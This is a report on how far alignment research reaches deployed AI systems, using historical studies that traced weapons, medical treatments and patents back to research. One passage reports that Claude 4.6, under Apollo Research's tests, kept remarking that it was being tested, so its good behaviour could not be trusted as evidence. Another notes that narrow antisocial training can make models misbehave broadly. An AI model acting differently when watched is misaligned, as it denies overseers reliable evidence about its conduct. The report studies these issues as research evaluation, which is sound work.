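# How much alignment research reaches deployed AI systems

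## What it means for research to reach a deployed system

Alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave as their developers and users intend. *The Alignment Project*, the UK AI Security Institute's description of a government-led research fund, gives the goal as powerful systems that "reliably act as we intend them to, without unintended or harmful behaviours". Some alignment researchers change how models learn. Others write tests for bad behaviour or build software that monitors models in use, and a few prove theorems about idealised agents that nobody has built.

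Writers disagree about how much the word "alignment" covers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines it as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and uses "control" for monitoring a finished system and stepping in where necessary. In the wide sense, alignment research includes both, along with the tests that show whether either has worked. The wide sense is more useful for asking what research reaches products, because a product usually depends on all three.

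Much of the work happens inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Arb Research, which publishes an annual review of technical AI safety, estimates that more than 500 people across the industry work on adjusting models' behaviour after their initial training. Other research takes place in university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, non-profits such as Redwood Research and METR, and government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute, one of the larger government bodies, has over 100 technical staff. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also fund research jointly with governments and philanthropies through the Alignment Project, which awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round.

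### From training data to a product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages that overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean a very large amount of data. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns from that data over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes how the resulting "base model" behaves. Developers train it further on chosen examples, and reward some outputs and penalise others. They typically alternate between this training and tests until the results meet their specification.

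In the fourth stage, engineers combine the model with other parts, such as a chat interface, web access and filters that block harmful requests or answers. The developer then releases the system to the public, business customers or its own staff. After release, it monitors how the system is used and updates it.

The fourth stage is where a model becomes a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains several models, which have included GPT-5, along with many other components. Research can change a model or the system around it. A new filter changes what users receive without changing the model. In this report, a deployed system means an AI model and its safeguards, once people outside the research team use them. This includes use by other staff within the company, which matters because developers rely on their own models before the public sees them.

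Research can reach a deployed system by four routes. The first is training, which includes changes to the data, the pretraining or the post-training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, came in this way. The second is runtime safeguards, which operate while the system is in use. They include filters, monitors and activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal states. The third is testing, through evaluations by the developer or by outsiders. The fourth is company policy, meaning the rules a developer sets for itself about which risks to look for and what protection a model needs before release. Twelve companies published or updated such policies in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

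How far a result has got is a separate matter, and four adoption levels describe it:

1. A developer cites the result.
2. A developer tries it on its own models.
3. A developer uses it for a released system.
4. A developer keeps it in later releases.

Adoption means documented use of a research result in building, safeguarding, testing or deciding to release a deployed system, so it begins at level 3. A citation or an experiment is only a step towards adoption. The routes and levels are this report's own categories, not established terms.

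For example, Apollo Research, an outside evaluation group, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6 for signs of misaligned behaviour, and Anthropic published the outcome in 2026. Apollo's methods entered by the testing route and reached level 3, because Anthropic then released the model. Similar tests on later Claude models would move the methods to level 4.

### The linear model and Stokes's alternative

The linear model of innovation is a long-standing account of how research becomes useful, in which basic research leads to applied research and development, then to production and diffusion. Benoît Godin (2006), in *The Linear model of innovation*, calls its origin nebulous and credits its survival, despite many declarations that it was dead, largely to statistics. Other writers trace it to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American wartime science. In *Science: The Endless Frontier*, Bush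 (1945) told the president that new products are "founded on new principles and new conceptions", and that these come from basic research, which he called scientific capital.

In *Completing the Bush Model*, the political scientist Donald Stokes draws two claims from Bush's report, that scientists do basic research without thought of practical ends and that this research nevertheless sets the pace of technological improvement. Together the claims made a case for government funding without government direction. They also imply that a funder can simply pay for basic research and wait.

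The model fits some history badly. James Watt built his steam engine before anyone had formulated the laws of thermodynamics, and the engine contributed a good deal to the science. Stokes's example is Irving Langmuir, who became fascinated by the surfaces of electronic components that General Electric manufactured. No scientist had seen such surfaces until industry produced them. Langmuir won a Nobel Prize for working out their physics, and the same work laid the basis for General Electric's patents. Research on language models looks more like Langmuir's case than like Bush's picture, since the models are manufactured and many of the puzzles they present did not exist until a company trained them.

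Stokes replaces the line with two questions, which ask whether the research seeks fundamental understanding and whether considerations of use inspire it. The answer to each can be a matter of degree, though Stokes draws them as a two-by-two table. The version here adds three styles of alignment research in the cells where they seem to fit best.

| | Use does not inspire the work | Use inspires the work |
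|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Pure basic research (Bohr). *Formal theory of agents, disputably* | Use-inspired basic research (Pasteur). *Most interpretability* |
| **Does not seek it** | Stokes left this cell unnamed | Pure applied research (Edison). *Post-training engineering* |

The old line from basic to applied research has no single place for work that seeks both understanding and use. Niels Bohr belongs at the basic end, because he had no immediate use in mind when he looked for a model of the atom. Thomas Edison belongs at the applied end, because he wanted commercial lighting and gave his staff no time to ask what their findings meant. Louis Pasteur would belong at both ends, because he wanted to understand disease and fermentation at the deepest level in order to deal with rabies, anthrax in sheep and spoilage in wine.

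Post-training engineering fits best in the Edison category. Arb Research describes it as nudging base models by optimising their output, and classes it as engineering. But training experiments sometimes produce results that need explaining. For example, researchers found that training a model on one narrow antisocial task can make it misbehave in many unrelated ways, and this finding has led to a line of research.

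Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model. Researchers who break a network down into its working components want to understand how it computes, and they also hope to predict its behaviour in new situations and modify its goals safely. Like Pasteur, they seek both understanding and practical use. Interpretability also includes work on steering a model by altering its internal activations, which is closer to Edison's mainly practical research.

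Formal theory of agents, which studies mathematically how an ideal decision-maker would reason and choose, is the hardest to place in Stokes's table. Its methods are abstract and it is not aimed at any product, which suggests Bohr. But *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) points out that the earliest writers on alignment were concerned with the risks and opportunities of highly advanced future systems. A theorist who works on agents for that reason has a use in mind, though a distant one. Stokes's table does not specify how near a use must be to count, so it does not settle whether that theorist belongs with Bohr or with Pasteur.

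Critics have faulted the table itself. Issues in Science and Technology's *RIP* objects that words like "basic" and "applied" classify research by the researcher's motive at the time, and so miss how other people later use it. *Donald Stokes' Un-Named Quadrant* proposes calling the fourth cell "Fermi's quadrant" and using it for work that puts existing knowledge to a new use, as the atom bomb did with nuclear physics. A fair amount of post-training would also fit that description.

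*Pasteur's Quadrant*, an essay on the forum LessWrong with the same title as Stokes's book, argues that any project has one goal at a given moment and that productive projects switch quickly between discovery and invention. A reader replied that one should then classify each step rather than the whole project, and that the distinction matters most when someone is asking for money. This seems right for alignment research, where an interpretability team may spend a year on theory and then a month on a monitor, and a funder mostly needs to know which of these the next grant would pay for.

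### Three problems for any estimate

The share of alignment research that reaches deployed systems depends on what counts as alignment research, and people disagree about that. Jha and colleagues separate three meanings of "AI alignment". Under the first, task reliability, a system is aligned if it does what people want it to do. Under the second, social judiciousness, it is misaligned if its outputs create or worsen undesirable trends in society. Under the third, takeover avoidance, it is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the world, and the fear is that an AI will pursue such a goal beyond human control. Much of what a post-training team does goes straight into a product. Nearly all of the team's work counts as alignment research if alignment means task reliability, but most of it does not if alignment means takeover avoidance.

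Existing surveys differ in what research they include. Arb Research leaves out security, misuse, policy and general capability tests, and concedes that its survey mostly captures problems people can already write papers about. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) draws its collection of safety papers partly from a list of organisations that includes the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Forecasting Research Institute alongside Anthropic, Google Research and Meta.

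The share of alignment research that reaches deployed systems depends on which research one counts. Suppose developers use 1 of 100 theory papers and 40 of 100 post-training papers. The share is then 1% for theory, 40% for post-training and 20.5% for the two combined. Counting staff or money instead of papers would change the share again.

The numerator is also hard to measure, because developers disclose only part of what they use. Some are highly transparent, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outsiders generally know little about how companies develop, safeguard and evaluate the most advanced models, and least of all about systems used only inside the company. Companies withhold some of this information to protect trade secrets. A method may be in use even if no public document mentions it, so counts based on public documents will tend to be too low, probably most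 of all for training methods. These counts may also include some methods that are no longer used, because companies have good reason to announce that they use a piece of safety research but little reason to announce that they have stopped.

Even a complete record of which research was used would not show what the research had caused. Edison noticed an odd effect when he heated a filament in a vacuum, but he only recorded it in a notebook and went on working on the light bulb. Stokes, who credits the observation to Nathan Rosenberg, remarks that Edison might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron if he had followed it up. J. J. Thomson discovered the electron anyway. Many adopted alignment methods could be similar, in that a second team would soon have developed them if the first had not.

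Counterfactual adoption is adoption that would not have happened, or would have happened later, without the research. The definition includes delay because a paper that brings a safeguard forward by a year has achieved something, even if another group would eventually have developed it. The methods that are easiest to trace into products may well have the least counterfactual adoption, because if a method also makes a model more useful, every developer has a commercial reason to invent it.

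### Adoption and safety benefit

A developer can use alignment research and get little safety from it. Casper and colleagues recount that when Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6, the model's outputs included so many remarks that it was being tested that Apollo could not treat its good behaviour as reliable evidence of alignment. The test still counts as adopted. It gave a useful warning about the limits of such tests, but this was less than it was meant to provide.

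Scores on safety benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, need similar care. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports that, across dozens of chat models, scores on many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability. A newer model will tend to score better on such a benchmark because it is more capable, even if nobody has worked on its safety. However, a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good.

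Whether research benefits a deployed system also depends on whose standard is applied. Someone worried about misinformation will welcome work that reduces a model's factual errors. Jha and colleagues note that someone worried about AI takeover may object to the same work because it makes the system more competent, and may want specific countermeasures alongside it. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that alignment techniques serve whatever values their owner chooses, so a government that wants to suppress information could use the same safeguards that a company uses against hate speech.

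Benefit is even harder to judge when the target is vague. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) observes that a user's "intention" can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. Once the result is known, it is easy to pick whichever meaning fits it. The paper proposes defining the target in advance, and anyone who wants to credit a research finding with making a system safer would have to do the same.

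Adoption still matters, because a method that works protects nobody until developers use it. Casper and colleagues judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. They consider the science on AI-generated sexual abuse imagery comparatively mature. The main obstacles there are agreeing on standards, getting companies to adopt the tools, and building safeguards that users cannot easily remove.

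## Tracing weapons and treatments back to the research behind them

Backward tracing starts from a finished product and identifies the research it drew on. Investigators took it up in the 1960s and 1970s because of a budget argument over whether governments should fund science with no use in mind, as Vannevar Bush had urged, or work on known problems. Three well-known studies reached conclusions that seem incompatible. Much of the disagreement comes from how the investigators counted research, and anyone who traces an AI model back to its research will face the same choices about how to count.

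### How Project Hindsight traced weapons

The US Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963, and its managers wanted to know what the money had bought. *Project Hindsight* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, is the final report of the study that followed. It covers 20 systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer, two sea mines, a cargo aircraft and a night-vision scope.

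For each system, a team of scientists and engineers looked for parts and techniques that the system's predecessor had lacked. They asked the people who made or used each new component where the idea had come from, then followed the trail through other people and documents to the originator. Each new idea, together with the work that first tested it, counted as one "event". The teams had about three months per system and documented 710 events, perhaps a third to a half of what a fuller search would have found.

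They classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Undirected science, meaning research done only to extend knowledge, made up 0.3%, or about two events. A recognised defence need motivated nearly 95% of the events. That need was often general, since only 61% of the events aimed to meet a particular system's requirement.

Much of the research also happened while the weapon was being developed. The developers of the Lance missile had been assured that the necessary science and technology existed, yet about 41% of Lance's events came after development started.

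The Hindsight report identifies four bodies of scientific work that many of the systems relied on: information and filter theory, inertial guidance, rocket engines and propellants, and transistor technology. Most of this research was not tied to any one weapon, but the people who guided it knew the design engineers' problems in detail. Much of it would fit what Stokes later called use-inspired basic research.

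### Why TRACES reached the opposite answer

Hindsight's early results were awkward for the National Science Foundation, which mainly funds non-mission research, done for the sake of knowledge without special regard to its application. The foundation commissioned a reply from the Illinois Institute of Technology. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) follows five innovations back to their origins: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites (compounds used in early computer memory) and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique for trapping reactive molecules in a frozen gas). Its researchers classed about 70% of the events they traced as non-mission research.

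The traces of the five innovations go back as far as the 1850s. The one for ferrites starts with crystal chemistry in 1895, runs through telecommunications, ceramics and magnetic theory, and ends with the first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s. Across all five, non-mission events tended to come much earlier than mission-oriented ones.

| Years before the innovation | Non-mission events that had already happened | Mission-oriented events that had already happened |
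|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 22% |
| 20 | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 62% |

Hindsight's teams looked back only to 1945, which gave them about 20 years at most. The TRACES figures allow a rough test of how much that matters. Of every 100 events, 70 are non-mission, and 49 of those happened at least 20 years before the innovation, so a 20-year search would find only the other 21. It would also find between 19 and 30 of the 30 remaining events, depending on how many were late development work. The non-mission share would then drop from 70% to between 41% and 53%. That is still far above 0.3%, so the look-back period cannot be the whole explanation.

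For many weapons, the effective window was shorter than 20 years. Bullpup, an air-to-surface missile, had its first production run in early 1958, only 13 years after Hindsight's starting date. The Hindsight report estimated that directed basic research took about nine years to appear in a system, while some undirected research took 20 or more. An undirected result with a 20-year lag would have had to exist by 1938 to be used in the first Bullpup, and the team's rules excluded anything that old.

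A comparison of the two studies in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019) defends the cut-off by pointing out that the number of events per system fell towards the early end of the window. This is reasonable evidence that 20 years captured most of the engineering, but weaker evidence that it captured most of the science, because people lose track of the sources of scientific knowledge more easily. In *Management Factors Affecting Research and Exploratory Development*, Bastress, Bovarnick and colleagues (1965) reported on a pilot for Hindsight run by the consultancy Arthur D. Little. They found that the basic knowledge behind an innovation had often passed into textbooks, and that the innovator usually had "absolutely no idea" which pieces of it he had used or who had produced them. Asking people for their sources will miss such knowledge however long the window is.

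The two studies' results also differed because they chose different kinds of innovation. Hindsight compared each weapon with the one it replaced, so it didn't count research that both weapons used. A new howitzer could depend heavily on old metallurgy and ballistics without either appearing as an event. TRACES chose new kinds of device, which had no close predecessor to compare with, and stopped at their introduction, before the years of engineering improvement that usually follow. Both results could therefore be right. The first electron microscope may have depended heavily on undirected science, and the tenth model mostly on engineering. Comparing this year's chatbot with last year's, as Hindsight did with weapons, would leave out reinforcement learning from human feedback if both models used it.

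Hindsight also gave every event equal weight. It counted the creation of the transistor as one event among 710, or about 0.14% of the total, the same as a modest change in a propellant. Yet the transistor transformed computers, which changed how engineers built weapons and what the weapons could do. Bastress and colleagues looked at several hundred ideas behind six weapons systems and judged only the transistor and a high-temperature shock tube, used to study gases, to be major breakthroughs. Both came from research rather than development. If one event in a hundred is basic research but supplies half of a weapon's improvement, an equal count gives basic research 1% of the credit, while a count weighted by contribution gives it 50%.

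Nobody found a satisfactory set of weights, though. The Mark 46 torpedo shows why. Its guidance system could search quickly, which was useful only because the torpedo was fast. The speed depended on a new fuel and motor, which required a better propeller and less noise. Without any one of these advances, much of the gain disappears, so each could be given most of the credit, and the shares would add up to far more than 100%. The Hindsight team had planned an index of research value against cost but never produced one.

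Classification also made some difference. The TRACES researchers sorted their events using looser definitions than Hindsight's, with a separate team for each innovation. Each agency also got an answer that suited its budget. The Department of Defense learned that its own programmes had financed about 85% of the new science and technology in its weapons, and the National Science Foundation learned that non-mission research came first.

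### The same design forty years later

In 2004 the US Army's science and technology executive asked for a smaller study modelled on Project Hindsight. *Critical Technology Events in the Development of Selected Army Weapons Systems* (Lyons, Chait and Long, 2006) summarises the results of that study, called Project Hindsight Revisited. Three people spent a year and a half on four systems (the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter, and the Stinger and Javelin missiles) and identified 134 critical events. These included some management decisions, such as the choice of a gas turbine over a diesel engine for the tank.

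Government laboratories produced about 40% of the events, industry about 28%, and the two working together about 20%. Most of the rest were management decisions or came from universities and allied countries. The government laboratories' share varied widely by weapon. They produced 55% of the events for the tank, where the Army had long experience with armour and guns, but only 17% for the missiles, where industry had built similar weapons before. A funder who had traced only the tank would have overestimated how much government laboratories contributed overall.

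As in the 1960s, most events fell late in the path from basic research to engineering. Lyons and colleagues warn against judging basic research by this result, because they too counted only improvements over the predecessor. They could have traced the tank's infrared sights back to quantum theory and found events all along the way, but that would have revealed little about what the Department of Defense had contributed to these particular weapons. They disagree with the original study's conclusion that science mostly served to explain the phenomena engineers were using. In their view, basic research directly supplied the foundations of the systems, usually well before the weapons programme began.

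### The dispute over medical treatments

In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson said that a great deal of basic research had been done and that "the time has come to zero in on the targets". Julius Comroe, a physiologist, and Robert Dripps, an anaesthetist, worried that politicians would apply a lesson from weapons to medicine. In 1976 they published their own study in *Science*, tracing medical treatments back to the research behind them.

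Grant, Green and Mason (2003) reconstruct Comroe and Dripps's method in *From Bedside to Bench*. Comroe and Dripps asked physicians to name the most important advances in heart and lung medicine, and specialists voted on a final ten, which included open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. Comroe and Dripps then worked with consultants to list 137 bodies of knowledge that these advances had required. They reviewed about 4,000 articles and chose 529 as "key". They judged that 41% of the key articles were not clinically oriented when written, and that 62% reported basic research.

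The two percentages measure different things. An article counted as clinically oriented if its author expressed even a brief interest in a human disease, not including speculation at the end. It counted as basic if the investigator tried to find the mechanism behind an effect, whether or not the work concerned a disease. Since 62% of the key articles were basic and only 41% lacked a clinical interest, at least a fifth were both basic and clinically oriented. The 62% is therefore the wrong number to cite in support of research without a practical aim.

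Grant and colleagues tried to repeat the study, this time for the intensive care of newborn babies, and had to give up. They had difficulty deciding what counted as essential knowledge. Doctors had known for some time that steroids given before a premature birth help the baby's lungs to mature, but the treatment became widespread only after a statistical analysis pooled the results of earlier trials. By that reasoning, the statistical method was essential too, and so was much of engineering and mathematics. They also found no systematic selection method that a second team could follow to arrive at the same list of articles. They concluded that the 1976 study was "not repeatable, reliable or valid" as reported.

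So they designed a different test, for which they surveyed British specialists in newborn care and picked five advances, including mechanical ventilation and ultrasound. For each advance, they collected recent papers, gathered everything those papers cited, kept the most-cited 5%, and repeated this until they had four generations of papers. Between 2% and 21% of the research was basic, depending on the advance, and the time lag was about 17 years.

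This result is no more secure than the one it challenged, and Grant and colleagues warn readers not to over-interpret it. Their study covered a different field from Comroe and Dripps's and classified papers as basic or clinical by the journal that published them. A study of how a disease works, published in a clinical journal, could be basic by Comroe and Dripps's definition and clinical by the new one. Keeping only heavily cited papers may also have removed older science that authors no longer cite. Grant later called the journal-based measure "too crude", in an email quoted in Speaking of Research's *In defense of "The Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science"* (2010).

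Greek and Greek (2010), in *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?*, use the low figures to argue against animal experiments in basic research. They also repeat one good criticism of the 1976 study, made by Richard Smith of the *British Medical Journal*. The study's ten advances left out the discovery that smoking damages the heart and lungs, which is arguably the most useful thing a heart or lung doctor could know. A clinical finding that people should stop doing something has no obvious place in a list of treatments.

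### What a backward trace can show

A backward trace can show that a product drew on a particular result, who produced that result, roughly how long it took to come into use, and how it reached the people who used it. Both the original Hindsight teams and Lyons and colleagues found that results were passed on largely through personal contact between researchers and engineers, and this finding does not depend on how one defines basic research.

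But every trace begins with a weapon or treatment that succeeded. Lyons and colleagues write that close teamwork was critical to all four of the systems they studied, and it may well have been. However, the Army fielded all four, and programmes it cancelled could have had equally close teams. Bastress and colleagues noted in 1965 that they had gathered no control sample of research that failed or went unused.

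The same gap makes it risky to base funding decisions on shares of events. Universities, industry and military laboratories contributed very different numbers of events to Hindsight's weapons. But the Hindsight team found that each group's share of events was within a few percentage points of its share of research money, and that no type of organisation was significantly more efficient than the others.

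Undirected science might look different in a similar comparison. Suppose the Department had paid for 10 undirected projects and 7,000 others. If two results from the first group and 708 from the second were used, the success rates would be 20% and about 10%, even though undirected science supplied only 0.3% of the events. The other projects could just as easily have the higher true rate. Finding out would require a list of everything the Department had funded, including the projects that led nowhere, and those can't be identified by tracing a missile back to the research behind it.

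## Following research findings forward into treatments and patents

Forward tracing starts from a set of research results and records which came into use. The investigator chooses the results without regard to what happened later, so the set includes the failures that Hindsight and its successors left out, and the investigator can calculate a success rate. The drawback is that the research has to be old, because no one can yet tell which of last year's results people will be using in 20 years.

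### What became of 101 promising discoveries

Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003), in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, searched six leading journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, for articles from 1979 to 1983 that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. They found 101 and, for each, looked for randomised trials (which assign patients to treatments by chance) and licensed clinical use up to October 2002.

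| Outcome by October 2002 | Articles | Share of the 101 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 | 27% | 19% to 36% |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 | 19% | 12% to 28% |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 | 5% | 2% to 11% |
| Used extensively | 1 | 1% | 0.2% to 5% |

This report calculates the intervals with a standard method for proportions, treating the 101 articles as a random sample of similar work. With counts this small, chance could easily explain the difference if one field had 5 licensed uses from 101 articles and another had 10. Comparing the success rates of several styles of research would require much longer lists of articles.

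Most of the losses came early, as 74 of the 101 technologies never reached a published randomised trial. Of the 27 that did, 19 (70%) had at least one favourable result, and 5 of those 19 were licensed. Longer follow-up would probably not have changed these figures much, because technologies with no published human study after 10 to 12 years rarely had one later.

Ioannidis, in *Materializing research promises*, offers one explanation for why 74 ideas were not tested in trials, which is that the scientists had promised too much. Most common diseases involve dozens or hundreds of genes, while the basic research of the 1980s typically examined one or a few biological pathways. If he is right, some of the 74 deserved to be dropped. The trace cannot show which ideas were neglected and which were rightly rejected, because nobody ran the missing trials.

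Some evidence suggests that developers were not simply choosing the best candidates. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes a review of 1,026 stroke treatments tested in animals. Those that were later tested in humans had reduced brain damage in animals by about as much as the rest. This finding covers only one disease and one measure of promise, but it is a reason not to treat adoption as a sign of quality.

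The strongest predictor of human trials was a company's involvement in the original article. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues found that a technology moved to trials about eight times faster when at least one of the article's authors worked for a company, with a 95% interval of 3 to 19. Ioannidis's 2006 essay gives slightly different figures, a tenfold increase for company authors and a threefold increase for company support.

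Neither figure shows that company involvement caused the trials. Companies may have joined research that already looked close to a product, which would produce the association even if their participation made no difference. Ioannidis suspects that companies mostly develop research they have been part of from the start, and seldom pick up work that others did independently. If so, an academic who adds a company co-author gains little unless the company also commits to the project. The same doubt applies to alignment methods invented inside a frontier developer. They might reach products because the inventors work near the product team, or because the company only studies problems that its products already have.

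The 5% figure also covers only articles that made bold promises in prestigious journals, which are a small and unusual part of basic science. An article counts as a success only if the promised use came about, so a failed cancer drug that became a useful laboratory tool would count as a failure.

### Where the 17-year figure comes from

The translation lag is the time between a research result and its use in practice. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues estimated it in a 2008 paper in *Science*, which Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research* quotes at length. They took treatments that at least one study with 1,000 or more citations had claimed to be effective, and traced each one back to the first article or patent that described how to prepare, isolate or synthesise it.

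The median lag was 24 years, and the middle half of the treatments took between 14 and 44 years. The median was 44 years for claims that later studies contradicted or weakened, and 17 years for the rest. Vitamin E and oestrogens, for example, had been available for decades before non-randomised studies reported that they improved survival by implausibly large amounts. The 24-year median therefore partly reflects new, exaggerated claims about old substances.

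This study traced backward from treatments that had become famous, so its 24-year median describes only research that reached use. In the list of 101 discoveries, only 5 were licensed after about two decades, so too few reached licensed use to give a median time. A funder who hears "24 years" might mistakenly expect half of all promising results to be in use by then.

An even more popular figure is 17 years. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on lags in health research and found that few were comparable. Three of them had arrived at 17 years while measuring different things:

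- Balas and Boren added together estimates for separate stages, from original research to implementation. One of the stages had a range of 6 to 13 years, and allowing for it turns their 17 years into a range of 17 to 23.
- Grant and colleagues' four-generation trace of newborn care ended in a recent paper and not in the clinic.
- Wratschko gave 17 years as the upper limit for the time from discovering a drug to selling it.

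Morris and colleagues suggest that the agreement may come partly from the difficulty of measuring long lags. Citation indexes, records and memories go back only so far, which limits how long the estimates can be. Investigators who trace research further back can find much longer lags. One entry in Morris and colleagues' table, from Comroe and Dripps's work, gives a lag of 306 years for the electrocardiogram. Only one of the 23 papers followed research through to its implementation in practice.

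The estimated return on research spending depends on the assumed lag. An earlier British study, which Wooding and Grant helped to write, estimated that the health gains from cardiovascular research gave a return of 9% a year with a lag of 17 years, 13% with a lag of 10 years, and 6% with a lag of 25 years.

A shorter lag is not always better, because some of that time is spent finding out whether a treatment is safe and effective. Morris and colleagues mention lidocaine, which doctors widely gave for 25 years as a preventive to heart-attack patients, without evidence that it worked. Lidocaine would count as a success if speed of adoption were the only measure.

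### Measuring distance with citations

Reading 101 articles and searching for their consequences takes a lot of work. Researchers can use citations to follow millions of papers at once, but they learn less about each link.

Weber (2013), in *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine*, used index terms to sort 20 million medical articles by whether they concerned animals, cells and molecules, humans, or a mixture. An article's "translational distance" is the smallest number of citation steps between it and an article purely about humans. If a human study cites a paper that cites a mouse study, the mouse study has a distance of 2. The average distance was 3.08 for articles about cells and molecules, 2.46 for articles about animals, and almost 4 for articles about botany.

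These averages leave out articles that never reach a human study, which make up about 62% of the cell and molecule articles and 80% of the animal articles. Weber therefore also calculated "translational closeness", the average of 1 divided by the distance, counting each article that never reaches a human study as zero. For example, if two papers have distances of 1 and 2 and a third never reaches a human study, the average distance is 1.5, because the third is left out, and the closeness is (1 + ½ + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.5.

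The correction moves articles about cells and molecules ahead of articles about animals, with closeness scores of 0.147 and 0.107, even though the successful molecular papers take a longer path. Any measure of adoption that averages only over the successes can mislead in the same way.

A purely human article is a weak endpoint, however, because it could be a survey of nurses and need not have changed anyone's treatment. *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research* (Hutchins, Davis and colleagues, 2019) used a stricter one, citation by a clinical trial or clinical guideline. Within 20 years, trials or guidelines had cited 30.4% of the papers whose relevant index terms were all human and 14.1% of those with no human terms. The share was highest, at 38%, for papers that were mostly but not entirely about humans.

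They also tried to predict early on whether a clinical article would cite a paper. They gave a machine-learning system 22 facts about each paper, such as its topics, how often other papers cited it and what those papers were about. With only two years of data after publication, the system was correct 84% of the time. Always predicting "no" would have been nearly as accurate for research articles published in 1995. Clinical articles eventually cited only 18.3% of them, so that rule would have been right about 82% of the time.

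The F1 score is more informative here. It combines precision (the share of predicted citations that happened) with recall (the share of actual citations that the system predicted), and a rule that always predicts "no" scores zero. The system scored 0.56, as it would if precision and recall were both 56%. In a separate comparison that used all the available citation data, it scored 0.68, compared with 0.52 for expert reviewers who had rated the papers' clinical impact. Early citations therefore do have predictive value, but a funder relying on them would misjudge many individual papers.

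Clinical citations might overlook deep discoveries whose influence is indirect. Hutchins and colleagues checked the key papers behind the Nobel Prizes in Physiology or Medicine from 1995 to 2018. At least one clinical article had directly cited the work behind every prize except the one for circadian rhythms. This is somewhat reassuring, but the number of citations is a poor measure of importance. The prize-winning paper on nitric oxide had 159 clinical citations, while the one on autophagy, the process by which cells recycle their own parts, had one.

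### How 80% and 5% can both be right

In *The Dual Frontier*, Jones and Ahmadpoor (2017) built a citation network from 4.8 million American patents and 32 million research papers. A paper has a distance of 1 if a patent cites it directly, and a distance of 2 if no patent cites it but a paper with a distance of 1 does. Of the papers cited at least once, 80% were connected to a later patent, and 61% of patents led back to a paper. The distance between linked papers and patents was usually 2 to 4.

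The 80% and the 5% from the 101 articles measure different things, though someone could cite the first to show that nearly all science is useful and the second to show that nearly none of it is. The 101-article study measured whether a particular discovery had become the treatment its authors promised. The network shows whether any chain of citations leads from a paper to any patent, which could be for an unrelated device that nobody ever made. An article could easily be linked to a patent in this way even if its discovery never became the promised treatment.

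The number of citation chains also grows quickly with each step. Suppose ten later papers cite a paper, and each of the eleven has a 5% chance of being cited directly by a patent. The probability that the original paper is linked to a patent within two steps is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%. If ten more papers cite each of those ten, the probability of a link within three steps is 1 − 0.95¹¹¹, or over 99%. This calculation assumes that the chances are independent, but related papers tend to succeed or fail together, so the true probability grows more slowly. Still, the example shows why a link at three or four steps is weak evidence that a paper mattered.

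The Kellogg School's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017), an account of the same research, gives an average of about six years between a paper and a patent application that cites it directly. Papers that patents cited directly were four times more likely than others to be among the most cited in their field. Jones takes this as a sign that there are still scientists like Pasteur.

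Researchers at universities and non-profit institutions wrote nearly 80% of the papers that patents cited directly, while the patents came mainly from companies. This suggests that companies don't ignore outside research. But they may well cite it often and rarely take it through clinical trials, because trials cost a great deal and a citation costs almost nothing. The 80% is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of all papers these institutions wrote. If that share was also 80%, patents cited their papers at the same rate as everyone else's.

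### What patent citations miss

The main legal purpose of a patent citation is to mark out what is new about the invention, not to record what the inventors learned from. In *Lens or Prism?* (2012), Roach and Cohen tested how much this matters by matching companies' patents with a survey of their research laboratories. They found that citations tracked knowledge that reached companies through publications but seemed to miss knowledge that passed privately or under contract. According to slides on the same work, *Measuring Knowledge Flows from Public Research* (2011), citations captured roughly half of the estimated contribution of public research.

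They are also wrong in the other direction. *Reliance on Scientific Ideas in Patenting*, by Arts and Melluso, summarizes several surveys of inventors. Between 30% and 65% of the patents whose inventors said they had relied on science cited no scientific paper. Inventors also said that about 50% to 70% of the papers their patents did cite had not been important to the invention. These two errors affect different papers, so a total could be roughly right while the list of which research mattered was badly wrong.

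Arts and Melluso used a different method, searching patents for technical phrases that had first appeared in scientific papers. "Epidermal growth factor", for example, first appeared in a 1967 paper and has since appeared in more than 23,000 American patents. By this measure, 96% of patents use at least one scientific idea, although only 22% cite a paper. At the time of the patent application, the average borrowed phrase was 46 years old and the average cited paper was 10 years old. This fits the Hindsight pilot's finding that basic knowledge had often passed into textbooks.

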